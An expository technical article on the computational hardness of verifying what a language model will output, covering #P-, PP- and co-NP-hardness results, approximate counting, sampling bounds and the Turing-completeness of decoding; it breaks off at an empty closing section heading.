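# Computational hardness limits on verifying what a language model will output

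## What does it mean to verify a language model's output, and how is the cost counted?

A language model is a program that takes a string of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, and returns the probability of every token that could come next. Here, verifying a model's output means establishing the probability that its response to a prompt will have a stated property, such as containing somebody's password or code with a known security hole. This is different from checking whether one particular answer is correct or working out which model wrote a text.

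A language model gives probabilities one token at a time, and each step takes little computation. But verifying its output is difficult because the property being checked depends on the whole response, and the number of possible responses is enormous.

### From next tokens to whole outputs

One evaluation of the model on a prompt plus the output so far is a forward pass. It yields the probabilities of all possible next tokens at once. Current language models are almost all autoregressive, meaning that the probability of a sequence x₁ … xₙ after a prompt p is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

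P(x₁ … xₙ | p) = P(x₁ | p) × P(x₂ | p, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | p, x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

A response ends with a special end-of-sequence token. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), a program that computes guaranteed bounds on the probability that a response has a given property, also treats a response as complete at a maximum length, since most deployed systems impose one.

The software around the model uses a decoding rule to turn the model's probabilities into text. Sampling draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt always gives the same output. Other rules change the probabilities before sampling, for example by discarding the least likely tokens. A verification question has to specify the rule, because a prompt can have a leak probability of zero under greedy decoding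 and of several per cent under sampling.

Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, study whether a model can disclose a protected string. They cover all these decoding rules by supposing that the decoder reads its randomness from a tape of m fair coin flips. The prompt and the tape together determine the output, so the leak probability is the fraction of the 2ᵐ tapes that produce a leak. Greedy decoding is the case m = 0, where that fraction is either 0 or 1. Computing the leak probability is therefore a counting problem, so the theory of such problems applies to it.

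### The property probability

Verification is well defined only if a program can check the property in question. Wadhwa and colleagues require a deterministic yes-or-no test on the complete response. The test can be a string match, a static code analyser, a trained classifier, or a second language model if it runs deterministically. Any guarantee is relative to the test. Harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so a proof that a classifier will almost never flag a model's output as harmful does not rule out harmful text that the classifier misses.

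Given such a test, the property probability of a prompt p is a sum over complete outputs:

Q(p) = Σ P(x | p), over all complete outputs x that have the property

A short English sentence is roughly 20 tokens long, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, sequences of that length. Since a forward pass scores every possible next token at once, a program that adds up the terms one by one needs a pass for each 19-token beginning, not each full sequence. That is still about 2 × 10⁸⁹ passes, which would take more than 10⁶⁹ years at a trillion passes a second.

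A sum with many terms can still be easy to compute. For example, the probabilities of all complete outputs add up to 1 (provided that generation always ends), so their sum is known without running the model. *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Boyd, Showalter and colleagues, 2022) gives a more useful comparison, which concerns predicting the token K places ahead from a vocabulary of V tokens. For a neural autoregressive model, exact calculation by enumeration takes on the order of Vᴷ⁻¹ model calls. For a Markov chain, where the next token depends only on the current one, it takes about K × V² operations. With K = 20 and V = 50,000, that is 5 × 10¹⁰ operations, which a laptop can easily handle. In a Markov chain, all histories that end in the same token have the same probabilities for what follows, so an algorithm can merge them and keep only V running totals.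 A neural model's next-token probabilities can depend on the entire prefix, so its histories do not merge in this way. A faster method might still exist, and counting terms cannot rule it out, because that requires an argument about all possible algorithms.

### Easy and hard queries

Some questions about a model's output are easy to answer. Computing the probability of a given token sequence takes one multiplication per token. For a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, one run over the finished sequence supplies every factor. This is because the network outputs a next-token distribution at every position, under the formal definition in *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers* (2025). (This does not extend to scoring a text, because the same text can split into tokens in many ways.) Conditioning on a fixed opening is also easy, because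 one can start generating from that opening, as Pachet and Roy (2026) observe in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*.

Finding out what the model will do with one prompt under greedy decoding, with a limit of L tokens, takes at most L forward passes and one check of the result. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) compares decoding to the Turing machine, the standard formal model of an algorithm with unlimited memory. If a model with no limit on its output length can carry out any computation, then no general method can determine whether its output will end.

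Four other queries are hard, including finding the most probable complete output. Greedy decoding does not reliably find it. For example, the first token might be A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. If A is followed by one of a hundred equally likely continuations, each output starting with A has probability 0.006. If B has only one possible continuation, that output has probability 0.4. Greedy decoding misses it because it picks A, the more probable first token.

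Verifying the output for one prompt can mean computing the exact value of Q(p) or only deciding whether Q(p) exceeds a threshold such as 1%. A decision to deploy usually needs only the threshold answer. Wadhwa and colleagues, for example, label a prompt "risky" when the probability of an acceptable response falls below a set level. But answering threshold questions is not much easier than computing the exact value. On Feng and Stiller's convention, Q(p) is a whole number of tapes divided by 2ᵐ, so anyone who could answer threshold questions quickly could find the exact value with m + 1 of them, halving the range each time.

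The most demanding query is whether Q(p) stays at or below the threshold for every prompt in a prompt domain, which is a declared set of prompts such as all those up to a certain length.

### The complexity classes

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the work grows with the size of the input. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, whether or not anyone can find the proof quickly. Lance Fortnow's primer in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows a significantly faster way to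 find one than trying all the groups. The field's standard example is satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true.

In a co-NP problem, every "no" answer has a short proof. One example is checking the claim "No prompt in this set makes the model leak under greedy decoding." A single leaking prompt disproves the claim, but if the claim is true, it may not have a comparably short proof.

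#P (pronounced "sharp P") contains counting problems. The answer is a number: how many assignments satisfy the formula, or how many tapes make the model leak. A pair of matrix functions shows how fine the line between an easy and a hard sum can be. The determinant of an n × n matrix is a signed sum of n! products, and Gaussian elimination computes it in polynomial time. Dropping the signs gives the permanent, and, as Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) recounts, Leslie Valiant proved that computing it is as hard as any problem in #P, even when every entry is 0 or 1.

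PP is the yes-or-no counterpart of #P. Its problems have the form "do more than half of these possibilities succeed?" The margin may be a single possibility out of 2ᵐ, far too small for random sampling to detect. PP contains all of NP. To see why, consider an algorithm that picks a random assignment, answers "yes" if it satisfies the formula, and otherwise answers according to a coin flip. The chance of "yes" exceeds one half exactly when a satisfying assignment exists. So deciding whether Q(p) exceeds a threshold is at least as hard in general as deciding whether some single output has a high probability.

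A problem is hard for a class if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem in the class, and complete if it is also in the class. The queries below are classified in these terms, from easiest to hardest.

| Query | Classification | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of one token sequence | polynomial time | follows from the factorisation |
| Most probable output | NP-hard to find; NP-complete as "does some output of length n have probability at least τ?" | Pachet and Roy |
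| No prompt in the domain leaks, greedy decoding | co-NP-complete | Feng and Stiller |
| Q(p) exceeds a threshold strictly between 0 and 1, one prompt | PP-complete | Feng and Stiller |
| Exact value of Q(p), one prompt | #P-hard | Pachet and Roy; Feng and Stiller |
| Q(p) is at most such a threshold for every prompt in the domain, sampling | co-NPᴾᴾ-complete | Feng and Stiller |

The classes in the second and third rows are complements of each other, and neither ranks above the other. The fourth and fifth are equally hard in the sense that either can be solved by asking a polynomial number of questions about the other. The superscript in the last row stands for a helper that answers PP questions instantly. Even if this helper handled each individual prompt, the search over prompts would remain.

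### What a hardness theorem establishes

The proofs behind the table are reductions. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a fast translation of every instance of A into an instance of B whose answer gives the answer to the original, so B is at least as hard as A. Here A is typically SAT or its counting version, and B is a question about a language model that the proof builds from the SAT formula.

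Such a theorem shows that a fast algorithm for one problem would yield fast algorithms for many others, which are believed but not proved not to exist. P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026. A few days earlier, in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) had put his confidence that the two classes differ at 96%. Whether #P has polynomial-time algorithms is also open. Evidence against such algorithms grew in November 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of an algebraic analogue, that no polynomial-size circuit that only adds and multiplies can compute the permanent. The #P-hardness of Q(p) is in one respect the safer result. By a theorem of Seinosuke Toda, a fast algorithm for #P would yield fast algorithms for NP and a hierarchy of classes above it, whereas nobody has shown that P = NP would make counting easy.

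In October 2026, OpenAI refuted one hardness assumption, the exponential-time hypothesis. It held that 3-SAT, the version of SAT with three variables per clause, takes time 2ᶜⁿ for some constant c > 0, where n is the number of variables. A month earlier, Feng and Stiller had used the hypothesis to argue that certifying one restricted kind of attention model takes time exponential in the width of its local window. Their conclusion may well still be true, but their argument no longer supports it. The classifications in the table never depended on the hypothesis, so they are unaffected.

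The new algorithm does not help much with Q(p), although it also counts satisfying assignments, the task from which the hardness proofs for Q(p) start. Its running time is still far from polynomial. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), it offers nothing new for problems such as the travelling salesman, because rewriting them as 3-SAT adds too many variables. A forward pass rewritten as a formula with a variable for each intermediate result would have the same problem. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

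The theorems also concern the worst case. They imply that any algorithm that is always right must be slow on some instances, but those instances may be contrived. Fortnow notes in his primer that even if P ≠ NP, solvers and neural networks could still do fine on the problems people care about.

The model is part of the input. With one fixed network and a fixed limit on length, there are finitely many prompts and outputs, so in principle a lookup table could answer every query in constant time. Pachet and Roy therefore consider a class of models, each with a short description from which a computer can calculate any next-token probability exactly in polynomial time. Feng and Stiller similarly take the model and the leak test as explicit circuits or programs. They write the length limits in unary, as a row of L marks, so that generating L tokens counts as polynomial work. Hardness here means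 that no single method handles every model in the class quickly. Feng and Stiller also construct fixed, idealised transformers for which the difficulty lies in the prompt instead, but the permitted lengths then have to grow without limit.

### Approximate answers

An estimate has additive error 0.01 if it lies within 0.01 of the true probability. This guarantee is useful for a property with probability 0.3, but it tells us little about one with probability 10⁻⁶, because an estimate of zero would satisfy it.

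Relative error is measured as a fraction of the true value. If the true value is 10⁻⁶, an estimate with 10% relative error must lie between 0.9 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. For any relative error below 100%, the estimate must be zero when the true value is zero and non-zero otherwise. The estimate therefore shows whether any output has the property, which can be NP-hard to decide.

The usual standard for success in approximate counting is a fully polynomial randomised approximation scheme (FPRAS). This algorithm takes an instance and a desired relative error ε and, with high probability, returns an estimate within that error. Its running time is polynomial in the instance size and 1/ε, so each extra decimal digit of accuracy can multiply the time by a fixed factor, such as 100 if the time grows as 1/ε². Raising the confidence from moderate to high takes little extra computation, because one can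 run the algorithm repeatedly and take the median.

### Two measures of cost

In theorems about complexity classes, running time is a function of the instance's size, which is the number of bits needed to write down the model, the prompt, the length limit and the threshold. Work on practical methods mostly counts forward passes. Wadhwa and colleagues use this unit because it does not depend on the hardware or the serving system. Sampling a response of K tokens takes K passes, so sampling a thousand responses of 200 tokens each takes 200,000 passes.

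The count ignores the length of the text before each pass, although a transformer pass takes more computation as that text grows, as Boyd and colleagues note. It also leaves out the computation needed to run the property test. This omission matters little for a string match, but it matters more when the test is itself a large language model.

The two measures also lead to different kinds of impossibility result. A method that uses the model only through forward passes has only the information those passes return. If beginnings with a total probability of 0.1 remain unexplored, and the property could still hold or fail after each of them, then two models can give the same results on every pass the method ran and still differ by 0.1 in Q(p). This argument needs no assumption about P and NP, but it doesn't apply to an algorithm that reads the model's weights. Hardness theorems about running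 time do apply to such an algorithm, but they rely on an unproved assumption.

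## How hard is it to compute the exact probability of a property?

Computing the exact value of Q(p) is #P-hard. Pachet and Roy prove this by taking an arbitrary logical formula and building an autoregressive model that writes a random assignment of true and false to the formula's variables, then checks whether the assignment satisfies the formula. The probability that this model stops at one particular length equals the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula. A fast way to compute that probability would therefore give a fast way to count satisfying assignments, a problem known as #SAT, which is #P-complete.

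### A model built from a formula

Suppose the formula has m variables. The model's vocabulary has five tokens: 0, 1, two fillers b₀ and b₁, and the end-of-sequence token. It generates text by these rules:

1. Each of the first m tokens is 0 or 1 with probability ½, whatever came before. Together the m bits give every variable a value.
2. If the assignment satisfies the formula, token m + 1 is the end-of-sequence token, with probability 1.
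3. If it does not, token m + 1 is b₀ or b₁ with probability ½ each, and the end-of-sequence token follows.

Every output has length m + 1 or m + 2, counting the end-of-sequence token. Each assignment comes up with probability 1/2ᵐ, so

P(length is m + 1) = (number of satisfying assignments) / 2ᵐ

Take the formula (x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃). It has three variables and eight possible assignments.

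| x₁ x₂ x₃ | x₁ or x₂ | not x₁ or x₃ | Output length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | false | true | 5 |
| 0 0 1 | false | true | 5 |
| 0 1 0 | true | true | 4 |
| 0 1 1 | true | true | 4 |
| 1 0 0 | true | false | 5 |
| 1 0 1 | true | true | 4 |
| 1 1 0 | true | false | 5 |
| 1 1 1 | true | true | 4 |

Four of the eight assignments satisfy both clauses, so the model writes an output of length 4 with probability 0.5. Someone who learned this probability without counting the assignments could multiply it by 8 to get the number that satisfy both clauses.

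With 300 variables the table would have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ rows, but the model stays small because its description is the formula plus a few fixed instructions. Each forward pass also takes little compute, since finding any next-token probability requires at most one check of the formula. The first m passes produce the same 50/50 probabilities for every formula, so they provide no information about the count. All the information is in the probabilities for token m + 1, which can follow any of 2ᵐ different sequences.

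Both clauses in the example contain two variables. *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* (Roth, 1993) contrasts deciding whether a formula of this kind has a satisfying assignment, which takes linear time, with counting the satisfying assignments, which is intractable. Applying Pachet and Roy's construction to such formulas gives models for which it is easy to tell whether Q(p) is zero but #P-hard to compute Q(p).

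Real language models never assign a probability of exactly 0 or 1, because softmax, the function that turns their scores into probabilities, always returns a positive number. The proof still works if the model instead stops at token m + 1 with probability 0.99 after a satisfying assignment and 0.01 after any other. If N assignments satisfy the formula, the probability of length m + 1 is then 0.01 + 0.98 × N/2ᵐ, and anyone who knows that probability exactly can solve for N.

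### The most probable output

The same model shows why finding the single most probable output is NP-hard. A satisfying assignment leads to one output, with probability 1/2ᵐ. A failing assignment leads to two outputs, one for each filler, so each has half that probability. In the example, these probabilities are 1/8 and 1/16. If any assignment satisfies the formula, the most probable output contains a satisfying assignment. If none does, all outputs are equally probable and all contain a filler. A program that finds the most probable output therefore also solves SAT, because the formula is satisfiable exactly when that output stops at token m + 1.

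Finding an output that is close to the most probable is also hard in general. If the model writes ten random fillers after a failing assignment instead of one, each failing output becomes 1,024 times less probable than a satisfying one. An algorithm that always found an output whose probability was within a factor of 1,000 of the highest would then also solve SAT.

### Fixed lengths, metre and infilling

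Pachet and Roy's interest is in generating text or music to a fixed form, such as a line with a set number of syllables. To sample from the model's own distribution, restricted to outputs that have some property E, a left-to-right generator has to reweight each candidate token a by its continuation probability:

P(a | prefix, E) = P(a | prefix) × P(E | prefix, a) / P(E | prefix)

Suppose the example model has to produce an output of length 4 and has already written 0. Without the length requirement, it would write 0 or 1 next with equal probability. But no assignment that starts with 00 satisfies the formula, and every assignment that starts with 01 does, so the continuation probability is 0 after 00 and 1 after 01, and the generator must write 1. In general, the continuation probability after i bits is the fraction of assignments to the remaining variables that satisfy the formula with its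 first i variables fixed, so computing it is another #SAT problem.

The fixed-length problem's hardness extends to metre because, if every token counts as one syllable, a line of exactly K syllables is an output of exactly K tokens. It also extends to infilling, which means writing the missing middle of a text whose opening and ending are given. Generation can start from the opening, but the ending is a condition on tokens not yet generated. In the simplest case, the opening is empty and the ending is just the end-of-sequence token at position L, which is the fixed-length problem.

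The theorem rules out only those fast exact samplers that compute the probabilities in the formula above. A sampler of a different design might not need them, but it would still have to produce a satisfying assignment whenever one exists, which is NP-hard. The simplest such sampler generates freely and discards every output that breaks the constraint. This gives exactly the right distribution, but it takes 1/Q(p) attempts on average, or about 10¹⁵ for a formula with 50 variables and one satisfying assignment.

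Practical systems give up exactness or change the model. Anticipation-RNN, a music generator, is a network separately trained to respect constraints, and DeepBach, which writes chorales in the style of Bach, repeatedly resamples parts of a score. Pachet and Roy also suggest that their results explain why language models so often miss a requested syllable count by one. Their results bear only loosely on these errors, because a model that reads the request in its prompt generates ordinary text after it and does not attempt exact conditioning. The errors could have a simpler cause, such as miscounting the syllables in a word.

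### Whether the model or the property makes the sum hard

These proofs use a very simple property, that the output has length L, which a small finite automaton can check by counting. Computing its probability is hard because the model's token at position m + 1 depends jointly on all m earlier bits. For a Markov chain, dynamic programming can compute the same probability quickly because different histories can lead to the same state.

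*Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (Ahmed, Belem and colleagues, 2025) gives an everyday example, the probability that a text of fixed length ends in the word "love". If tokens were independent, a single lookup would give this probability. For an autoregressive model, it is a sum over all the texts that could come before the word. Pachet and Roy's construction covers this case if the model is changed to end with "love" when the assignment satisfies the formula and with another word when it does not.

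Ahmed and colleagues locate a separate difficulty in properties such as toxicity or politeness, which only a neural classifier can test. Nobody knows how to extend the classifier's verdict on a prefix by one token without running it again on the whole text. An example from Feng and Stiller shows that a property can make the problem hard even when the randomness is trivial. Let the output be a row of independent fair coin flips, and give each position a whole-number weight. The output passes if the positions that came up 1 have at least half of the total weight W, which is even. Flipping every coin turns a sum S into W − S, so sums above and below W/2 are equally likely, and

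P(pass) = ½ + ½ × P(S = W/2)

The probability that a random subset of the weights adds up to at least half of their total exceeds ½ exactly when the weights can be split into two groups with equal sums. Deciding whether such a split exists is an NP-complete problem called Partition. For example, the weights 3, 1 and 2 split evenly, and five of their eight subsets reach half the total, giving a probability of 0.625. For the weights 4, 1 and 1, which have no even split, the probability is exactly 0.5. The problem is hard only when the weights can be large, because an algorithm can solve it quickly for small weights by keeping a table of every possible running total.

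### Is the probability above a cutoff?

Feng and Stiller's basic construction for a single prompt is even more direct than Pachet and Roy's. A program ignores its prompt, reads m random bits from its tape, and outputs a protected one-token string exactly when the bits satisfy a given formula. Each tape that leaks the string corresponds to one satisfying assignment, so counting the leaking tapes is #P-hard. The problem is also in #P, because one run of the program checks any tape, so it is #P-complete.

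The output in this proof is one token long, yet a single forward pass gives the probability of any one-token output directly. Both are true because the program in the proof uses its random bits before it chooses a token. Feng and Stiller prove that if a system first computes a table of probabilities and then makes one random draw from it, Q(p) is easy to read off the table. They extend this to longer outputs in which only a few positions have more than one possible token. Twenty positions with two options each give about a million paths, which is few enough to list, but 200 such positions give about 10⁶⁰.

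Deciding whether the leak probability is above zero is NP-complete, since one leaking tape proves that it is. Feng and Stiller prove that deciding whether the probability is above a fixed cutoff is PP-complete for every cutoff strictly between 0 and 1. They start from the question of whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a formula, then move the cutoff from one half to another value, such as 1%.

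For the three-variable example, their method adds ten random bits, which pick one of 1,024 values. For 16 of the values, the program leaks if the assignment satisfies the formula. For two more it always leaks, and for the other 1,006 it never does. If N of the eight assignments satisfy the formula, the leak probability is (2N + 2)/1,024. The example has N = 4, exactly half, so the probability is 0.98%. With N = 5 it would be 1.17%. The leak probability therefore exceeds 1% exactly when more than half of the assignments satisfy the formula.

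As the number of variables grows, the probabilities in the two cases on either side of the cutoff get exponentially close. The hardness of the threshold question depends on these near-ties. If the probability is known to be well away from the cutoff, ordinary sampling is enough to tell which side it is on.

The hardness also depends on how long the formula's clauses are. In 2021 Shyan Akmal and Ryan Williams gave a polynomial-time algorithm that decides whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a formula whose clauses have at most three variables each, although counting the satisfying assignments exactly is #P-hard. Feng and Stiller therefore need clauses of unlimited length for their result at a fixed cutoff. The exact value of Q(p) can still be recovered from m + 1 threshold questions without contradicting this, because those questions need cutoffs with up to m binary digits, which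 become finer as the number of variables grows. Akmal and Williams's results are for a cutoff fixed in advance.

### Answers after a reasoning chain

Many language models write out intermediate steps, a chain of thought, before they answer. Suppose the answer is a single word, "yes" or "no". If the model answered immediately, one forward pass would give the probability of "yes". If it first samples a chain r, the probability is a sum over every chain it might have written:

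P(yes | p) = Σ P(r | p) × P(yes | p, r), over all complete chains r

One forward pass at the end of a chain gives only the second factor, the probability of the answer given that chain. Suppose that 60% of the chains, by probability, lead to a point where "yes" has probability 0.99, and the rest lead to a point where it has probability 0.02. The overall probability of "yes" is then 0.602, which no single pass gives. Making the model answer without a chain would measure a different probability. Greedy decoding would reduce the sum to one chain, but it would also change the probability being computed.

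Pachet and Roy's construction fits this pattern if the m bits are the chain and the model then writes "yes" when they satisfy the formula. Feng and Stiller get the same result with one fixed transformer whose prompt describes a logical circuit. The transformer samples a string of random bits, evaluates the circuit on them token by token, and finishes with one of two answer tokens. It uses nucleus sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches a set level and samples among those. This leaves two tokens to choose from at each random bit and one at every other step. If the transformer has enough tokens to finish, the probability of the first answer equals the fraction of random strings on which the circuit outputs 1.

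Deciding whether that answer is more likely than not is therefore PP-hard, even for a single fixed network. The result does not directly cover any trained model, because it assumes an idealised transformer whose numerical precision grows with the length of the prompt and whose attention averages only over the highest-scoring positions. But the argument relies only on ordinary behaviour in the chain, where the model makes random choices early and computes on them later.

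Nowak, Svete and colleagues (2024) prove a broader correspondence in *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They show that language models with chain of thought can represent the same family of distributions over strings as probabilistic Turing machines, which can flip coins. They consider it a category error to compare language models with ordinary Turing machines, which accept or reject strings rather than define distributions over them. Feng and Stiller point out that the proof allows unlimited numerical precision and has the model generate without a prompt.

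### Bayesian networks and recurrent networks

The connection between probabilities and counting predates language models. A Bayesian network describes a joint distribution by giving each variable a table of probabilities that depends only on a few other variables, its parents. Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, traces the hardness results to Gregory Cooper, who proved in 1990 that exact inference in these networks is NP-hard, essentially because they can encode SAT. Roth's 1993 paper reduced several kinds of probabilistic reasoning, including inference in Bayesian networks, to counting satisfying assignments. This counting is intractable even for some very restricted formulas, such as those with no negations.

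These results carry over almost directly to autoregressive models. If we list the variables of a Bayesian network so that parents come before their children, and treat each variable as a token, then the probability of the next token given all earlier ones is a single table entry. The network is therefore an autoregressive model whose forward passes take very little compute, and the probability that its last variable is true is a property probability. In this sense, the hardness of computing Q(p) was implicit in the literature of the 1990s. Pachet and Roy added an explicit statement for language models and showed how simple the property can be.

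*Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) studies single-layer recurrent neural networks (RNNs) with rational weights. RNNs, the neural language models of the time, read one token at a time and carry a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. The paper proves that finding the most probable string is NP-complete if the string's length is at most polynomial in the size of the network. The proof reduces from the problem of deciding whether a system of linear inequalities has a solution in which every variable is 0 or 1. The same reduction shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can come arbitrarily close to the highest probability.

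This result surprised Chen and colleagues. In a probabilistic automaton, the most probable string can be hard to find because many paths may produce the same string, and its probability is the sum over all of them. An RNN processes each string in only one way, yet finding its most probable string is still hard. The proof uses weights constructed for the purpose rather than learned in training, but a very simple network is enough.

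### Outputs of unlimited length

If a model's output can be arbitrarily long, no algorithm can answer some questions about it, because the growing text can serve as the memory of a general-purpose computer. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves this for transformers with softmax attention, which models use in practice and which spreads its weight over all earlier positions. Previous proofs assumed hard attention, which puts weight only on the highest-scoring positions.

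Jiang and colleagues' transformers imitate a counter machine, a simple computer that can only increase or decrease a few counters and test whether they are zero. Softmax attention suits this task because it can compare how often different tokens have appeared so far. To handle arbitrary inputs, the transformers also need information about the distance between tokens. Without it, the construction could not even recognise palindromes.

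Some fixed transformer of this kind will therefore write an "accept" token if the program described in its prompt eventually halts, and otherwise run forever without writing one. Its decoding is deterministic, so the probability that its output ever contains "accept" is either 1 or 0. An algorithm that could estimate this probability to within 0.4 for every prompt would distinguish the two cases and so solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved undecidable in 1936. The probability is therefore uncomputable even when this much additive error is allowed and the model is fixed in advance.

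Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, also give evidence for a commercial model, Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 under greedy decoding. They add each new token to the end of a long text and move the model's context window along it, so a limited window can process a text of any length. They showed that this set-up matches a Lag system, an old model of computation, and that a Lag system with 2,027 rules can simulate a universal Turing machine. They then found one system prompt under which Gemini applied all 2,027 rules correctly. Testing each rule covers every computation, provided that the model always gives the same response to the same input.

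Universality does not even require training, because randomly initialised language models have it too, according to *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*.

In a related result, Chen and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide, for every RNN, whether generation ends with probability 1. They build an RNN that simulates a Turing machine while the probability of stopping shrinks rapidly at each step. If the machine never halts, finite strings receive less than 15% of the total probability. If it halts, a counter in the network starts to grow and eventually makes stopping almost certain, so finite strings receive all the probability. Training does not guarantee that generation ends either, since they give a small two-layer network that is at a local optimum for its training data but may never stop.

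A program can always approximate Q(p) from below by listing longer and longer outputs and adding up the probabilities of those that have the property. If generation is certain to end, the total probability of the unlisted outputs shrinks towards zero, so the program can stop once its sum is guaranteed to be within 0.01 of Q(p). Chen and colleagues use this kind of listing to find the most probable string of an RNN that is certain to stop. But they prove that no computable function of the network's size bounds the length of that string, so nobody can calculate in advance how long the search could take.

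A maximum output length makes the problem decidable, because only finitely many outputs remain. But a simulated program that would halt one step after the limit now counts as one that never halts, so the question is no longer the same.

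## Does an approximate answer cost less than an exact one?

An approximate answer takes little computation if the allowed error is additive. About 18,000 sampled responses are enough to estimate the probability that a response has a given property to within 0.01, however long the responses are. A bound on relative error is much harder to guarantee. No fast algorithm can guarantee one for every autoregressive model unless satisfiability has a fast randomised algorithm, which few complexity theorists believe.

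### Estimating to within a fixed distance

Suppose we sample n responses to a prompt independently, test each one, and take the fraction that have the property as the estimate of Q(p). Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that this estimate is off by ε or more:

P(|estimate − Q(p)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

To prove it, let X be 1 if a response has the property and 0 otherwise. For any s > 0, the chance that the estimate is too high by at least ε is at most e^(−snε) times the nth power of the average of e^(s(X − Q(p))). Because X is either 0 or 1, that average is at most e^(s²/8). Setting s = 4ε minimizes the resulting bound, e^(−snε + ns²/8), and gives e^(−2nε²). The same bound holds for estimates that are too low, and adding the two bounds gives the factor of 2.

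If the estimate may fail with probability δ, setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence, this is ln(40)/0.0002, or 18,445 samples after rounding up. The number of samples does not depend on output length, vocabulary size or model size, which affect only the computation per sample. With responses of 200 tokens, the estimate takes about 3.7 million forward passes. Raising the confidence to 99.9999% takes about four times as many samples, and cutting the error to 0.001 takes a hundred times as many.

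Sampling is no use when the error has to be exponentially small, because the number of samples needed grows as 1/ε². *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* (Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi, 2019) proves that counting the satisfying assignments of a formula with v variables to within 2^(v/2 − 2) is as hard as counting them exactly. The proof builds a new formula whose count is a perfect square. For example, the three-variable formula from the previous section has four satisfying assignments. Adding a fourth variable, and enforcing the formula only when that variable is true, gives 4 + 8 = 12 satisfying assignments. Combining two copies with separate variables gives an eight-variable formula with 12² = 144, and the permitted error is 2^(8/2 − 2) = 4. The neighbouring squares are 121 and 169, so the square root of any estimate within 4 of the true count rounds to 12, and subtracting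 8 gives the original count.

With 100 variables, the permitted error is 2⁴⁸, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ of all assignments. Hoeffding's formula then requires about 30 times as many samples as there are assignments. Chakraborty and colleagues point to published methods that use additive approximation to save work when training probabilistic logic models and querying probabilistic databases, but tolerances this small save no work in the worst case.

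### Why relative error is hard to guarantee

Pachet and Roy treat only exact computation, but their model also gives a proof that general autoregressive models have no FPRAS unless NP = RP. They build the model from a formula, and Q(p) is positive exactly when that formula is satisfiable. An FPRAS with a relative error of 50% would distinguish zero from non-zero with high probability, and so decide satisfiability.

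A procedure can also use the same FPRAS to find a satisfying assignment. It sets the first variable to true and runs the FPRAS on the remaining formula. If the estimate is positive, it keeps that value; otherwise it switches the variable to false. After repeating this for every variable, it checks the finished assignment and answers "satisfiable" only if the check succeeds. A "satisfiable" answer is therefore always correct, and if each run has a high enough probability of success, the procedure rarely misses a satisfiable formula.

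RP is the class of problems solvable by randomized polynomial-time algorithms that never give a false "yes" and that answer "yes" at least half the time when "yes" is correct. The procedure would put SAT in RP, and since every NP problem translates into SAT, all of NP would be in RP. RP is already contained in NP, so the two classes would be equal.

A looser approximation guarantee would not avoid this hardness result, because the proof only needs the estimate to distinguish zero from non-zero. An algorithm whose estimates were always within a factor of a million of the true value would also decide satisfiability.

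The proof relies on probabilities that are exactly zero, which softmax cannot produce. If the model stops at token m + 1 with probability 0.01 after a failing assignment, Q(p) is at least 0.01, and sampling quickly estimates it with small relative error. The proof still works if that probability is 2⁻²ᵐ, because Q(p) is then about 2ᵐ times larger for a satisfiable formula than for an unsatisfiable one. But this requires the model's scores for different tokens to differ by about 1.4m, or 416 for a formula with 300 variables. The theorem therefore needs models whose scores can grow with the size of the formula.

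Approximating a count to within a given relative error can be hard even when it is easy to tell whether the count is zero. Trevisan notes in *Notes for Lecture 6* (2008) that approximating the number of satisfying assignments is NP-hard for formulas with two variables per clause.

Other counting problems are #P-hard to solve exactly but do have an FPRAS. *Randomized Algorithms* (Garcia-Patron) describes one that amounts to counting the bad outputs of a program that outputs a row of fair coin flips. An output is bad if it matches any of t patterns, each of which fixes some positions and leaves the rest free. If every pattern fixes 50 positions, plain sampling would need about 10¹⁵ attempts to match a given one. The algorithm instead picks a pattern, with probability proportional to the number of outputs that match it, and fills the free positions at random. It counts the result only if no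 earlier pattern on the list matches it, so that each bad output counts once.

With t patterns, at least one draw in t counts toward the estimate on average, however rare bad outputs are, so 3t ln(2/δ)/ε² draws are enough for a relative error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For ten patterns, 10% relative error and 95% confidence, that is about 11,000 draws. The method requires generating outputs that match a chosen pattern. For a language model, this is the infilling problem, which is hard in general.

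### What samples show about rare outputs

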